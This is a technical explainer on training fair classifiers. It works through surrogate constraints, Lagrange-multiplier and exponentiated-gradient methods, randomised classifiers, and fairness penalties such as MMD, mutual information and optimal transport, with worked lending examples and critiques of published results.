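Suppose repayment is more common in Group A. A good score will then be higher on average in Group A because it predicts repayment. The condition allows exactly as much covariance between score and group as this difference in repayment explains. If repayment is equally common in both groups, Cov(Y, S) is zero, so the condition requires zero covariance between score and group. For a linear score, the condition is a single linear equation in the weights, so training remains convex.

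Woodworth and colleagues also proved that if the features, the sensitive attribute and the label are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, a linear score satisfies equalized correlations exactly when it satisfies equalized odds. In that setting, the equalized-odds predictor with the lowest squared error is itself linear, so using the simpler condition does not increase the error. But sex, race and two-valued labels do not follow a bell curve, and Woodworth and colleagues stress that the equivalence generally fails outside the Gaussian case. For classification, the theorem therefore motivates the simpler condition but does not guarantee that it produces equalized odds.

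### Equal mean scores and unequal selection rates

A group's mean score can hide almost any selection rate, as an invented example with ten people in each group shows.

| | Scores | Mean score | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | nine people at +1, one at −9 | 0 | 90% |
| Group two | one person at +9, nine at −1 | 0 | 10% |

The covariance is zero, but the gap is 80 percentage points. If all twenty people would repay, the constraint of Donini and colleagues also allows this classifier. So does the later surrogate from Zafar's group, since the negative scores add up to −9 in each group.

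The problem can also arise without extreme scores. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a mean of 1, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 4 in the other, the selection rates are 84% and 60%. Equal means guarantee equal rates only if the scores are distributed the same way around the mean in each group.

Donini and colleagues guarantee that the true gap exceeds the surrogate by at most a correction term, which is small when each group's average score is close to its average decision, counting approvals as +1 and refusals as −1. In the table, the average decisions are +0.8 and −0.8 while both average scores are 0, so the correction is 0.8 and the guarantee allows a gap of up to 80 points, which is the actual gap. Lohaus and colleagues object that the correction is not convex, so a developer can check it only after training, when computing the gap itself is just as easy.

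Zafar and colleagues also claim that, conversely, if the selection rates are equal, the covariance will be approximately zero in a large enough training set. This is false in general. Suppose that half of one group score +10 and the other half −1, while in the other group half score +1 and half −10. Both selection rates are 50%, but the mean scores are +4.5 and −4.5. With groups of equal size, the covariance is 2.25 however many people there are. The claim would hold if the whole distribution of scores were the same in both groups, which is a much stronger condition than equal selection rates. A tight covariance limit can therefore exclude a classifier that satisfies demographic parity perfectly.

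Zafar and colleagues found that equal selection rates went with a covariance near zero in their experiments. They acknowledge that they only observed this relation and did not derive it. The observation is useful evidence about logistic regression on the Adult and Bank datasets, but it does not carry over to other models.

A similar problem arises when developers equalise losses instead of scores. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that groups with equal losses can still differ on evaluation measures such as the area under the curve, which summarises how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

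### How the surrogates fail in training, and a remedy

Lohaus and colleagues identified two ways in which surrogates based on mean scores go wrong in practice. One is that they do not constrain the intercept. Adding the same number to every score shifts both group means equally, so the surrogate does not change, but the selection rates can change a lot. If we add 2 to every score in the table, Group one's selection rate stays at 90% and Group two's rises from 10% to 100%. The gap falls from 80 percentage points to 10, while the surrogate stays at zero. The training loss alone therefore determines the intercept.

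The other problem is worse for flexible models, which can satisfy the constraint by giving a few people extreme scores. This shifts a group's mean but leaves nearly all decisions unchanged. Lohaus and colleagues trained a kernel classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, on 1,000 people from Adult. They varied both the fairness tolerance and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. The true gap depended largely on the regularisation strength, and when regularisation was weak, the fairness tolerance had no influence on it.

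They also examined an approach by Wu and colleagues (2019), which uses a convex function for the upper limit on the gap and a concave one for the lower limit. This keeps the problem convex and guarantees a limit on the true gap. On the toy dataset of Lohaus and colleagues, however, no classifier satisfied both constraints when the guaranteed limit was 1.13 or less in each direction. A gap in selection rates can never exceed 1, so any achievable symmetric guarantee was worthless. With a lower limit of zero, the problem had no solution even when the upper limit was 1.95.

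Their remedy, SearchFair, uses a surrogate to steer the classifier but measures success by the true gap. It minimises

training loss + λ × (convex surrogate for the signed gap) + β × (regularisation)

where λ and β are weights. "Signed" means that the surrogate has no absolute value. Raising λ therefore moves the classifier from favouring one group towards favouring the other, and somewhere in between the gap should be zero. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, the true gap in the population changes continuously with λ. If it is positive at one value of λ and negative at another, it must be zero at some value between them. SearchFair finds that value by repeated halving: it trains a classifier at the midpoint, measures the gap, and keeps the half of the interval in which the sign changes. The surrogate does not have to be accurate, as long as it pushes the gap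 far enough to change its sign.

Experiments on six datasets, each repeated ten times, compared SearchFair after ten halvings with the constraints of Zafar and Donini at a tolerance of zero. SearchFair always brought the gap close to zero. Only a non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues, which tracks the true rates, matched it. The mean-score constraints gave reasonable results on the Adult and Dutch datasets with a linear model, but failed on both with a more flexible kernel. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, they helped little with either kind of model.

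SearchFair guarantees a small gap between groups, up to sampling error, but it doesn't guarantee a useful classifier. For demographic parity on Adult, SearchFair and every other method that closed the gap gave nearly everyone the same prediction. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than the threshold, so a classifier that predicts a low income for everybody is right about 76% of the time, only nine points below an ordinary logistic regression. That loss can look tolerable on a graph even though such a classifier has learned nothing about who earns more.

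### When a surrogate leads to the right classifier

Surrogates for accuracy, such as the logistic loss, are Fisher consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the score, minimising them produces the same decisions as minimising the error rate. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, worked out when this still holds with a surrogate for fairness added.

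They study penalties, not hard limits. For demographic parity with equally costly errors, the true objective amounts to

½ × (share of wrong answers) + λ × p(1 − p) × (Group A's selection rate − Group B's)

The original objective is the classification error plus λ times the gap in selection rates between groups. Replacing the error with the logistic loss and the selection rates with mean scores gives the logistic loss plus λ times the covariance used by Zafar and colleagues. Song and colleagues proved that the two objectives lead to the same decisions if λ is not too large.

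The reason is visible for a single applicant. Let q be the chance that someone with these features will repay, and r the chance that such a person belongs to Group A. The surrogate objective is lowest when the score, converted into a probability by the logistic function, equals

q − λ × (r − p)

The classifier approves an applicant if this adjusted chance is above one half, and the true objective leads to the same rule. For example, if q is 0.55, r is 0.7, p is 0.5 and λ is 0.5, the adjusted chance is 0.45. A classifier trained on either objective would therefore refuse this applicant, although one trained only for accuracy would approve them.

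Their general theorem covers other convex surrogates and gives necessary and sufficient conditions, subject to some regularity assumptions. These conditions depend only on the surrogates' slopes at a score of zero, where decisions change. One of them has no counterpart in ordinary classification. For demographic parity, it requires the accuracy surrogate's slopes for the two labels to differ by exactly as much as the fairness surrogate's slopes for the two groups. Otherwise, the surrogate objective trades accuracy against parity at a different rate from the true one. For the logistic loss with the covariance penalty, they also show that if imperfect training leaves the surrogate objective within e of its minimum, the true objective is within √(e/2) of its own minimum. For example, if the surrogate objective is 0.02 above its minimum, the true objective is at most 0.1 above its own.

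The limit on λ keeps everyone's adjusted chance between 0 and 1. For an applicant with q = 0.1 and r = 0.9, when p = 0.5, the adjusted chance becomes negative once λ exceeds 0.25. Lowering that applicant's score then always improves the surrogate objective, so the score tends to minus infinity and no best classifier exists. In a simulation where the largest permitted λ was about 1.18, the excess in the true objective was small below that value and rose steeply above it.

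This limit probably explains much of what Lohaus and colleagues found. A very flexible model can treat each person in the training data separately, with q and r each equal to 0 or 1. For a defaulter in Group A, q is 0 and r is 1, so the largest permitted λ is zero. Only regularisation then stops the model from producing the extreme scores that make the covariance misleading.

Consistency also doesn't determine which λ to use. Zafar and colleagues note that a covariance limit is equivalent to a penalty with a particular weight, but the weight that makes the covariance zero is not generally the one that makes the gap zero. A developer who wants a particular gap has to measure it and adjust λ, as SearchFair does. The theorem also allows the score to be any function of the features, so it doesn't guarantee consistency for a linear model.

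Song and colleagues tested their method on 150,000 consumer credit records, comparing borrowers under 25 with older ones. They applied equal opportunity to the label, serious delinquency within two years, so the gap they reduced is in how often the classifier detects future defaulters in each age group, not in how often it rejects reliable borrowers. With a hinge-loss classifier, raising λ from 0 to 0.9 cut the gap from 12.7 percentage points to 0.15, while the cost-weighted error hardly changed. Raising λ to 2 widened the gap to 48.9 points.

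The figure of 0.15 is more precise than the data justify. Only about 217 of the borrowers under 25 defaulted, so a different decision about one of them would move that group's rate by almost half a percentage point.

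## Constraining the gap itself with Lagrange multipliers

An algorithm can penalise the gap itself, rather than a surrogate for it, and adjust the weight on the penalty until the gap is within the tolerance. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier.

In the earlier example of a lender with an income threshold, everyone in Group A earns $40,000 and everyone in Group B earns $20,000. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 80% of Group A and 40% of Group B would repay. A threshold of $30,000, which admits only Group A, is wrong for 30% of applicants and leaves a gap of 100 percentage points. A threshold of $10,000, which admits everyone, is wrong for 40% of applicants but leaves no gap.

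Write R(f) for the overall risk, g(f) for the gap, t for the tolerance and λ for the price, which cannot be negative. The Lagrangian is

L(f, λ) = R(f) + λ × (g(f) − t)

The learner chooses the classifier f to make the Lagrangian small, and a second player chooses the multiplier λ to make it large. The second player gains by raising λ when the gap is above the tolerance and by lowering it, if necessary to zero, when the gap is below. At equilibrium neither player can gain by changing its choice alone, and the learner then has the lowest risk that the tolerance allows.

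Suppose the tolerance is 50 points. If the multiplier is below 0.10, the $30,000 threshold has the lower penalised risk, because the errors it avoids outweigh the penalty for its gap. If the multiplier is above 0.10, approving everyone has the lower penalised risk. At exactly 0.10 the two are equal, and the learner can choose between them at random for each applicant. With equal chances, the gap is 50 points and the risk is 35%. The multiplier also measures how much accuracy is lost to parity, since each 10 points of extra tolerance lowers the risk by 1 point.

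### From a price on the gap to a cost for each decision

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to play this game with an ordinary learning algorithm. Their method handles linear constraints, which have the form

M μ(f) ≤ c

Here μ(f) is a list of averages, such as each group's selection rate, M holds the weights that combine them into gaps, and c holds the tolerances. Each average can cover any set of people whose membership doesn't depend on the classifier's decisions. This allows selection rates, true and false positive rates, and group risk under zero-one loss, but not the share of approved applicants who repay, because the classifier decides who is approved. Each gap needs two constraints, one for each direction. A fixed limit on a ratio can also be written in this form, since "Group B's rate is at least 0.8 times Group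 A's" is a linear inequality.

Because a selection rate is an average of decisions, a Lagrange multiplier on a gap in selection rates acts as a penalty or reward on each decision. Suppose group one makes up 20% of N people, the classifier selects its members too often, and the multiplier on its selection rate minus the other group's is 0.25. Selecting one more member of group one raises that group's rate by 1/(0.2N), which adds 0.25/(0.2N) = 1.25/N to the Lagrangian. One wrong answer adds 1/N, so this penalty is equivalent to 1.25 mistakes. Selecting one more member of the other group narrows the gap and subtracts 0.25/(0.8N), which is equivalent to 0.3125 mistakes.

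| | Cost of selecting | Cost of rejecting | Cheaper answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one, positive label | 1.25 | 1 | reject |
| Group one, negative label | 2.25 | 0 | reject |
| Other group, positive label | −0.3125 | 1 | select |
| Other group, negative label | 0.6875 | 0 | reject |

With the multiplier at this value, the learner does better to reject a member of group one even when the label is certain to be positive. In the other group, it does better to select anyone whose chance of a positive label exceeds 34%, instead of the usual 50%. A learner that can tell the groups apart will therefore reject all of group one. The gap then reverses, and the multiplier has to decrease. Once it falls below 0.20, the learner again does better to select the members of group one who are certain to be positive.

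Agarwal and colleagues measure gaps from the overall rate. If λₖ is the net price on group k's gap and pₖ is its share of the population, the extra cost of selecting one of its members is

λₖ / pₖ − Σⱼ λⱼ

A multiplier of 0.3125 on group one's gap from the overall rate gives the same values as in the table. Dividing by pₖ avoids the weakness of the covariance, which small groups barely affect. If group one were 2% of the population, a multiplier of 0.25 on the gap between the groups would add 12.5 to the penalty for selecting each of its members.

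### The exponentiated-gradient algorithm

The learner has to find a classifier with a low total cost, given the cost of each answer for each person. The developer can try this with any algorithm that accepts weighted cases, by labelling each person with the lower-cost answer and using the difference between the two costs as the weight. In the table, a positive case in group one becomes a negative case with weight 0.25.

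Agarwal and colleagues then proceed in rounds:

1. Give every constraint a score θₖ, starting at zero.
2. Convert the scores into prices, λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)), where B is a cap on the total of all prices.
3. Work out everyone's costs at these prices and train a classifier on them.
4. Measure how far this classifier exceeds each tolerance, multiply the excess by a step size and add the result to that constraint's score.
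5. Average the classifiers and the prices from all rounds so far, and stop when neither player could gain more than ν by switching from the average.

In the first round all the multipliers are equal, so the penalties for being above and below the overall rate cancel, and the learner trains an ordinary unconstrained classifier. After that, the exponential function makes the multiplier on a persistently violated constraint rise quickly. The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained models at random for each decision. The method requires the sensitive attribute only during training.

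The algorithm needs at most 4ρ²B² log(K + 1)/ν² rounds, where K is the number of constraints and ρ is the largest amount by which any classifier can violate one of them. For demographic parity, going from two groups to a hundred raises the number of constraints from four to 200 but only about triples this limit.

On the training data, the resulting classifier's risk is within 2ν of that of the best randomised classifier that satisfies the constraints, and it exceeds each tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. With B = 20 and ν = 0.01, that excess is at most 5.1 percentage points. Doubling B halves the permitted excess but quadruples the limit on the number of rounds.

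These guarantees assume that the learner always finds the classifier with the lowest total cost. No fast algorithm can do this in general, so the hardness theorem for fair classification still applies, and the method leaves the difficulty to the learner. In practice the learner is usually something like logistic regression, which minimises a surrogate for the costs. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) call their own, similar algorithm a "principled heuristic" in this situation. A surrogate does less damage here than in a constraint on mean scores, because the multipliers depend on the actual rates and keep rising while a gap remains.

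Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on Adult, COMPAS, Dutch census records and a study of law graduates taking the bar exam. They varied the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.1. Almost every method tested reduced the gaps substantially with little loss of accuracy, though error rose more on the Dutch data. Their method generally matched or outperformed two earlier methods that alter the training data. The earlier method that reweights cases often left a large gap, and the one that relabels cases near the decision boundary often reduced accuracy more than necessary.

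### Negative weights

If the developer keeps the original labels instead of relabelling each case with the lower-cost answer, the weight of a case is the cost of the wrong answer minus the cost of the right one. For a positive case in group one this is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so a mistake lowers the objective. With zero-one loss this does not matter, because a weight of −0.25 on one label is equivalent to a weight of 0.25 on the opposite label.

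With squared error, a negative weight does matter. The term −0.25 × (f(x) − 1)² is concave and falls without limit as the prediction moves away from 1 in either direction. If other cases do not outweigh it, the training problem is no longer convex and may have no solution.

Constraints on group risk can give a whole group a negative weight. Suppose group one, with 20% of the people, now has the lower risk, and the price on the gap in risk is 0.25. The learner's objective becomes

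0.8 R₂ + 0.2 R₁ + 0.25 (R₂ − R₁) = 1.05 R₂ − 0.05 R₁

Every additional error in group one now improves the objective, which therefore rewards levelling down directly.

Diana and colleagues point out that methods of this kind generally produce negative weights when they require equal risks. With exact linear regression, they could compare such a method with their own only on bicycle rental data, where no weight happened to become negative. The similar game for worst-group risk uses only non-negative weights.

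For classification, Diana and colleagues used a workaround called paired regression, which fits one linear regression to the cost of each answer and picks the answer with the lower predicted cost. Negative costs cause no trouble as regression targets, but they do as weights. Diana and colleagues say the equal-risk method restricted them to this workaround, but that is too strong for classification, because switching labels also removes the negative weights. This is how Agarwal and colleagues could use logistic regression. When the target is a number, there is no opposite label to switch to, so negative weights remain a problem.

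### Randomised classifiers and the objection to them

In the income example, no single threshold has a gap of 50 points. The best single classifier within the tolerance approves everyone and is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 35% for the randomised one. As the multiplier moves back and forth across 0.10, the learner switches between the two thresholds, and the average over many rounds approaches an even mixture. Averaging also makes the risk and every rate linear in the probabilities of drawing each model, which makes the problem convex and guarantees that the game has an equilibrium.

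The example is extreme because it contains only two kinds of applicant. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) relates the advantage of randomised classifiers to how many people share exactly the same chance of a positive label. When nearly everyone has a different chance, a lender can usually change one decision at a time by moving a threshold, so it has little need for randomness.

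Experiments by Agarwal and colleagues are consistent with this. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a grid of fixed multiplier values, trained one classifier at each and kept the one with the best trade-off. These single classifiers sometimes did not reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but they performed almost as well as the randomised ones on test data. The grid is practical only for a few groups, because four groups already need three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

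The main objection to randomised classifiers is that they can treat like cases differently. Two loan applicants with identical records may receive different answers, and the lender can explain the rejection only by pointing to the random draw. The rejected applicant also has a reason to apply again. One reply is that both applicants had the same chance. This is a reasonable defence when there are too few places for equally qualified people, but a much weaker one when the decision is whether to detain someone before trial.

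Drawing one model and using it for everybody would treat identical cases the same way, but the guarantee would no longer apply, because it covers only the average over many draws. In the income example, the lender's gap would be either 0 or 100 points.

In 2019, Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan proposed a procedure that turns a randomised classifier into a deterministic one with approximately the same overall rates. They noticed that it typically gives similar people very different predictions. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) examines their question of whether a deterministic classifier can preserve the overall rates and also treat similar people similarly. Large differences between similar cases are unfair, and they also make manipulation easier, since an applicant may be able to reverse a decision by changing one detail.

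### A surrogate for the learner and the true rate for the price-setter

Developers seldom have a learner that can solve the whole cost-sensitive problem in each round. Neural networks, for example, learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a model's parameters and so cannot follow a selection rate directly. The solution of Cotter and colleagues, in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018), is to give the two players different objectives:

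- learner: minimise R(f) + λ × (smooth surrogate for the gap)
- price-setter: raise λ while the true gap exceeds the tolerance

This method is called the proxy-Lagrangian. In the earlier example of two groups with equal mean scores, it measures the 80-point gap in selection rates and raises the multiplier, which pushes the mean scores apart in favour of the group with the lower selection rate. SearchFair uses the same idea for a single gap. The final classifier does not have to satisfy the surrogate constraint, which leaves more room to find an accurate classifier.

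The drawback of this design is a weaker kind of equilibrium. In the original game, one player's gain is the other's loss. This is no longer true when the players have different objectives, and there is no known efficient method for finding a point where neither player could do better by changing its strategy alone.

Cotter and colleagues use a weaker condition. Over all the rounds, the learner must do nearly as well as any fixed choice would have. The player that sets the multipliers must pass a stricter test, called low swap regret: it could not have gained much by following a rule such as "whenever the first constraint had the largest multiplier, give the largest multiplier to the second instead". They prove that these conditions are enough to obtain a classifier that nearly satisfies the true constraints. Its performance is nearly optimal compared with classifiers that satisfy the surrogate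 constraints, so a poor surrogate can still weaken the guarantee.

### Many classes and several criteria at once

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the algorithm to classifiers with more than two classes, such as low, medium and high risk. Its version of demographic parity requires the classifier to assign each class equally often in every group. Equalized odds requires the same among people with the same true class. With two groups and five classes, demographic parity takes 20 constraints and equalized odds takes 100. In each round, every person has a weight for each class, and the learner trains on that person's highest-weighted class.

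They tested logistic regression with and without the constraints on seven datasets with at least three classes, using ten-fold cross-validation. The table shows the results for demographic parity, where the gap is the largest difference between the groups in how often the classifier assigns any one class.

| Dataset | Gap without constraint | Gap with constraint | Accuracy without constraint | Accuracy with constraint |
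|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice | 0.117 | 0.075 | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Crime rates | 0.382 | 0.193 | 47.4% | 34.3% |
| Drug use | 0.213 | 0.082 | 68.7% | 68.2% |
| Law school | 0.083 | 0.018 | 66.6% | 67.3% |
| Obesity | 0.050 | 0.050 | 66.8% | 68.7% |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.214 | 0.053 | 47.3% | 48.0% |
| Wine quality | 0.115 | 0.057 | 45.4% | 45.9% |

The gap narrowed on six of the seven datasets, usually with little change in accuracy. Boubekraoui and colleagues conclude that the method improves fairness without compromising performance, but accuracy fell by 13 points on the crime data. The wine result is weak evidence because both classifiers are barely more accurate than one that gives every wine the most common grade, which would be right for 45.3% of the wines and have no gap. When random forests replaced logistic regression, a method that resamples the training data performed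 best.

Boubekraoui and colleagues also imposed demographic parity and equalized odds together. With two classes and unequal base rates, these criteria conflict, so combining them makes sense only with a generous tolerance. In the lender example, the base rates differ by 20 points. If equalized odds holds and the selection rates differ by at most 5 points, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 25 points, compared with 70 for the original classifier in Group A.

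del Barrio and colleagues state this conflict for labels of every kind, but it can disappear with three or more classes. Suppose 40% of each group belongs to class 3, while classes 1 and 2 make up 40% and 20% of one group and 20% and 40% of the other. A classifier that recognises class 3 perfectly and assigns everyone else to class 1 satisfies both criteria, although it cannot tell classes 1 and 2 apart.

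On Adult, the choice of constraint made a large difference. The second column of gaps in this table shows the largest difference between groups in how often the classifier correctly labels members of a given class.

| Constraint | Gap in selection rate | Gap in recognising a class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.185 | 0.140 | 83.6% |
| Demographic parity | 0.018 | 0.269 | 81.7% |
| Equalized odds | 0.095 | 0.042 | 82.2% |
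| Both | 0.077 | 0.119 | 82.9% |

Constraining demographic parity alone nearly doubled the other gap. The combined constraint reduced both gaps, but each by less than the constraint on that gap alone did. The combined constraint's higher accuracy is suspicious, because adding a constraint cannot improve the best achievable accuracy on the training data. The algorithm probably enforced the combined constraints less strictly. Training took about 6 seconds with the combined constraints, 10 with either single constraint and 2 for plain logistic regression, which fits this explanation.

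Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, first derived the best possible classifier under such constraints. For demographic parity it chooses the class i with the highest value of

(chance of class i) + Σₐ λᵢₐ × (1 − rₐ / pₐ)

where rₐ is the chance that someone with these features belongs to group a and pₐ is that group's share of the population. If the features make membership of group a twice as likely as average, the score for class i changes by −λᵢₐ. A positive price therefore makes the classifier less likely to assign class i to people who probably belong to that group.

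Their training method, OptFair, also alternates between running a learner and updating the multipliers. It avoids negative weights by adding the same constant to the reward for every answer. For the positive case in group one, selecting has a reward of −0.25 and rejecting has a reward of 0. Adding 1.5 changes these to 1.25 and 1.5. Rejecting still has the higher reward, and the training loss can now use both numbers as weights. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual extension of the logistic loss to many classes, and it is convex in the scores when the weights are positive. However, a large constant makes the rewards nearly equal in proportion, so small errors in training are more likely to change the decision.

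Zhang and colleagues proved that the average over rounds approaches an equilibrium, to within the learner's average error. They compared OptFair with four other training methods on Adult and on three tasks with at least four classes: Brazilian school exam results, US census incomes and celebrity photographs. OptFair generally had a better trade-off between accuracy and the gaps than the others, and on Adult the equalized-odds constraint sometimes raised accuracy.

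They train one more model, using the average multipliers, for users who need a deterministic classifier. This would not be enough in the income example, because at a multiplier of 0.10 both thresholds have the same penalised error, and neither has the 50-point gap the lender wanted.

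## Fairness penalties added to the training loss

The methods with Lagrange multipliers adjust the price on a gap until the gap fits the tolerance. Many developers skip this step and choose one weight before training. They then solve

minimise over f in F:  R(f) + w × U(f)

where R(f) is the training loss, w is the weight and U(f) is a fairness regulariser, a number that grows with unfairness. This is convenient, because a neural network already learns by gradient descent on a single loss and the developer only has to add a term. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how large a gap a given weight will leave.

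### When a weight can replace a tolerance

Suppose we plot the lowest achievable risk against the size of the gap. If this trade-off curve is convex, every point on it is a solution for some weight, so a developer can reach any tolerance by choosing the weight well. If the curve has a bulge, some solutions are out of reach. Suppose a lender can choose between three classifiers:

| Classifier | Risk | Gap | Risk plus w × gap |
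|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10% | 20 points | 10 + 20w |
| Middle | 14% | 8 points | 14 + 8w |
| Strict | 15% | 0 points | 15 |

With a tolerance of 10 points, the middle classifier is the best choice, but no weight w gives it the lowest total. Its total is higher than the loose classifier's when w is below 1/3, and higher than the strict classifier's when w is above 1/8. As w passes 0.25, the solution jumps from the loose classifier to the strict one.

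*Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. It gives the general rule that a fixed weight can reach only points on the curve's convex envelope, which is the highest convex curve that never rises above the original. Developers cannot easily check beforehand whether part of the curve lies above this envelope, because finding such a part means solving the constrained problem.

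A lender who accepts randomised classifiers does not need the middle one, since randomly using the loose classifier 40% of the time and the strict one 60% gives the same gap with a risk of 13%. Penalising the squared gap instead can select the middle classifier. With a weight of 0.013, the totals are 15.2, 14.8 and 15.0, and the middle classifier has the lowest. If its risk were 14.5%, however, no weight on the squared gap would select it either.

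*FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) notes that the penalised problem becomes equivalent to the constrained one as the penalty's weight grows without limit, provided the penalty is zero only for fair classifiers. The constraint in this result allows no gap between groups, and few developers want one that strict.

### Squared and absolute penalties

Suppose the gap is 0.20 without a penalty, and each unit of gap closed costs c in accuracy. If the remaining gap is g, the risk has risen by c × (0.20 − g). Adding a squared penalty, w × g², gives a total that is lowest at

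g = c / (2w)

or at the original gap if that is smaller. Adding an absolute penalty, w × |g|, makes each unit of remaining gap cost w and save c. The total is therefore lowest with no gap when w exceeds c, and with the whole gap when w is below c. The table shows the remaining gap when c is 0.1.

| Weight | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
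| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0 |

The squared penalty never closes the gap completely, because its gradient with respect to the gap shrinks as the gap does. The absolute penalty's gradient has the same magnitude at any nonzero gap, so a finite weight is enough to close it. But training tends to overshoot, because the gradient stays at full size near zero and changes sign when the gap does.

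In practice, the loss is flat at the unpenalised optimum, so the first small reductions in the gap barely raise it and later ones raise it more. With an absolute penalty, training then stops reducing the gap where the next unit of reduction would raise the loss by w. This probably helps to explain why so many experiments report a much smaller gap with little drop in accuracy.

### Penalties on averages

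Gradient descent needs a penalty that changes smoothly, so developers usually compute it from predicted probabilities instead of decisions. The simplest penalty is the gap between the groups' average probabilities:

U = |average of h(x) in Group A − average of h(x) in Group B|

where h(x) is the predicted probability of a positive label. This is the true gap in selection rates only if the lender draws each decision at random with probability h(x). With a fixed cutoff it can be badly wrong, because equal averages can hide very different selection rates, as with the surrogates based on mean scores.

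The fairret framework of Buyl and colleagues generalises this penalty. For each group k it computes

vₖ = |γₖ / γ − 1|

where γₖ is a statistic such as the group's selection rate and γ is the same statistic for everyone, and it combines the values with a norm. Dividing by γ stops the model from reducing the penalty merely by lowering every group's rate in proportion. The statistic can be a ratio whose denominator also depends on the classifier, such as the share of approved applicants who repay, which the method of Agarwal and colleagues excludes. Buyl and colleagues found such ratios far harder to equalise in their experiments. The framework also includes penalties on the distance between a model and its projection onto the set of fair models.

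Other penalties measure how far the decision Ŷ and the group S are from being statistically independent. Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover (2012) uses mutual information:

U = Σ p(ŷ, s) × log[p(ŷ, s) / (p(ŷ) p(s))]

where the sum covers every combination of decision and group. *MIFair* (2026) generalises it to a choice of fairness definitions. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, use a measure related to the chi-square statistic in a method called FERMI:

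U = Σ p(ŷ, s)² / (p(ŷ) p(s)) − 1

For the lender with selection rates of 69% and 40%, mutual information is 0.024 (with natural logarithms) and FERMI's measure is 0.051. The same weight therefore has a different effect with each penalty, so a developer who switched between them would need to retune the weight.

In *Dr. FERMI*, which also adapts the penalty to a changed population, Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023) motivate such measures by pointing out that zero covariance does not imply independence. This objection holds for a covariance computed from raw scores, but with two groups and a yes-or-no decision, zero covariance between decision and group does imply independence. In that case, FERMI's measure is the size-weighted sum of squared gaps divided by the variance of the decisions. Lowy and colleagues compute it from average predicted probabilities, so it gives no more control over decisions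 at a fixed cutoff than the simple gap does. As with other size-weighted measures, a small group barely affects it. Its advantages are that it handles many classes and groups and works with small batches of data.

### Penalties on whole score distributions

If the scores have the same distribution in both groups, the selection rates are equal at every cutoff. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions by comparing pairs of people. It uses a kernel, a function that gives a similarity of 1 to identical scores and less to scores further apart, such as the Gaussian kernel k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)² / l²). Then

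MMD = (average k within Group A) + (average k within Group B) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

With unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. The kernel length l determines how sensitive MMD is to fine differences between them. If l is much larger than the range of the scores, MMD is approximately 2 × (difference in means)² / l², so with a wide kernel it again compares only averages.

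The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how much pairs of people with similar scores also tend to have similar sensitive attributes. It also works for attributes such as age that do not divide people into groups. With two groups coded 0 and 1, and the product of two people's codes as the kernel for the attribute, HSIC equals MMD multiplied by (p(1 − p))², where p is one group's share. For a group of 1%, this factor is about 0.0001.

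Optimal transport measures how far the scores in one group would have to move to match those in the other. When both groups have m members, the calculation is to sort each group's scores, pair people of equal rank and compute

U = (1 / 2m) × Σ (difference between the scores at rank i)²

*Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (Le, 2026) also gives a formula for groups of unequal size, which splits people between partners. If Group A has three members and Group B has two, the middle person in Group A is split equally between the two members of Group B. Le proves that, as the samples grow, the points where training can settle approach those for the whole population. The proof requires smooth models and a smooth cost, such as the squared difference. In toy examples with a non-smooth cost and model, the sampled objective consistently had a false local minimum.

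Adversarial training replaces the penalty formula with a second model, the adversary, which is trained to predict the group from the classifier's output or from one of its internal layers. The classifier's loss is lower when the adversary predicts poorly. This method is also commonly used to learn representations that omit chosen attributes. An adversary's failure is weaker evidence than a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of zero that group information is absent, because a better adversary might have succeeded.

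| Penalty | What the groups share when the penalty is zero |
|---|---|
| Gap in average probability; correlation with the group | Average predicted probability |
| Mutual information or FERMI's measure, computed from average probabilities | Average predicted probability of each class |
| MMD or HSIC with a Gaussian kernel on scores; optimal transport | The whole distribution of scores |
| Adversary | Whatever this adversary could have used to tell them apart |

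A small transport penalty guarantees much less than a penalty of zero. If everyone in Group A scores 0.51 and everyone in Group B scores 0.49, the penalty is 0.0002, but a cutoff of 0.50 produces a gap of 100 percentage points. A developer who penalises differences between whole score distributions therefore still has to measure the gap in decisions.

### Rare groups in small batches

Large models learn from mini-batches, small random samples of the training data. The average loss in a batch is an unbiased estimate of the average loss in the full data, meaning it is right on average, but most fairness penalties are biased when computed on a batch.

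A batch often contains nobody from one of the groups being compared. If a group makes up 2% of the data, 27% of batches of 64 people include none of its members. If half of the group have a positive label, more than half of the batches include none of its positively labelled members, who are the only ones an equal opportunity penalty can use. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a transport penalty that requires no extra calculation for batches without relevant cases, which are common when there are many classes.

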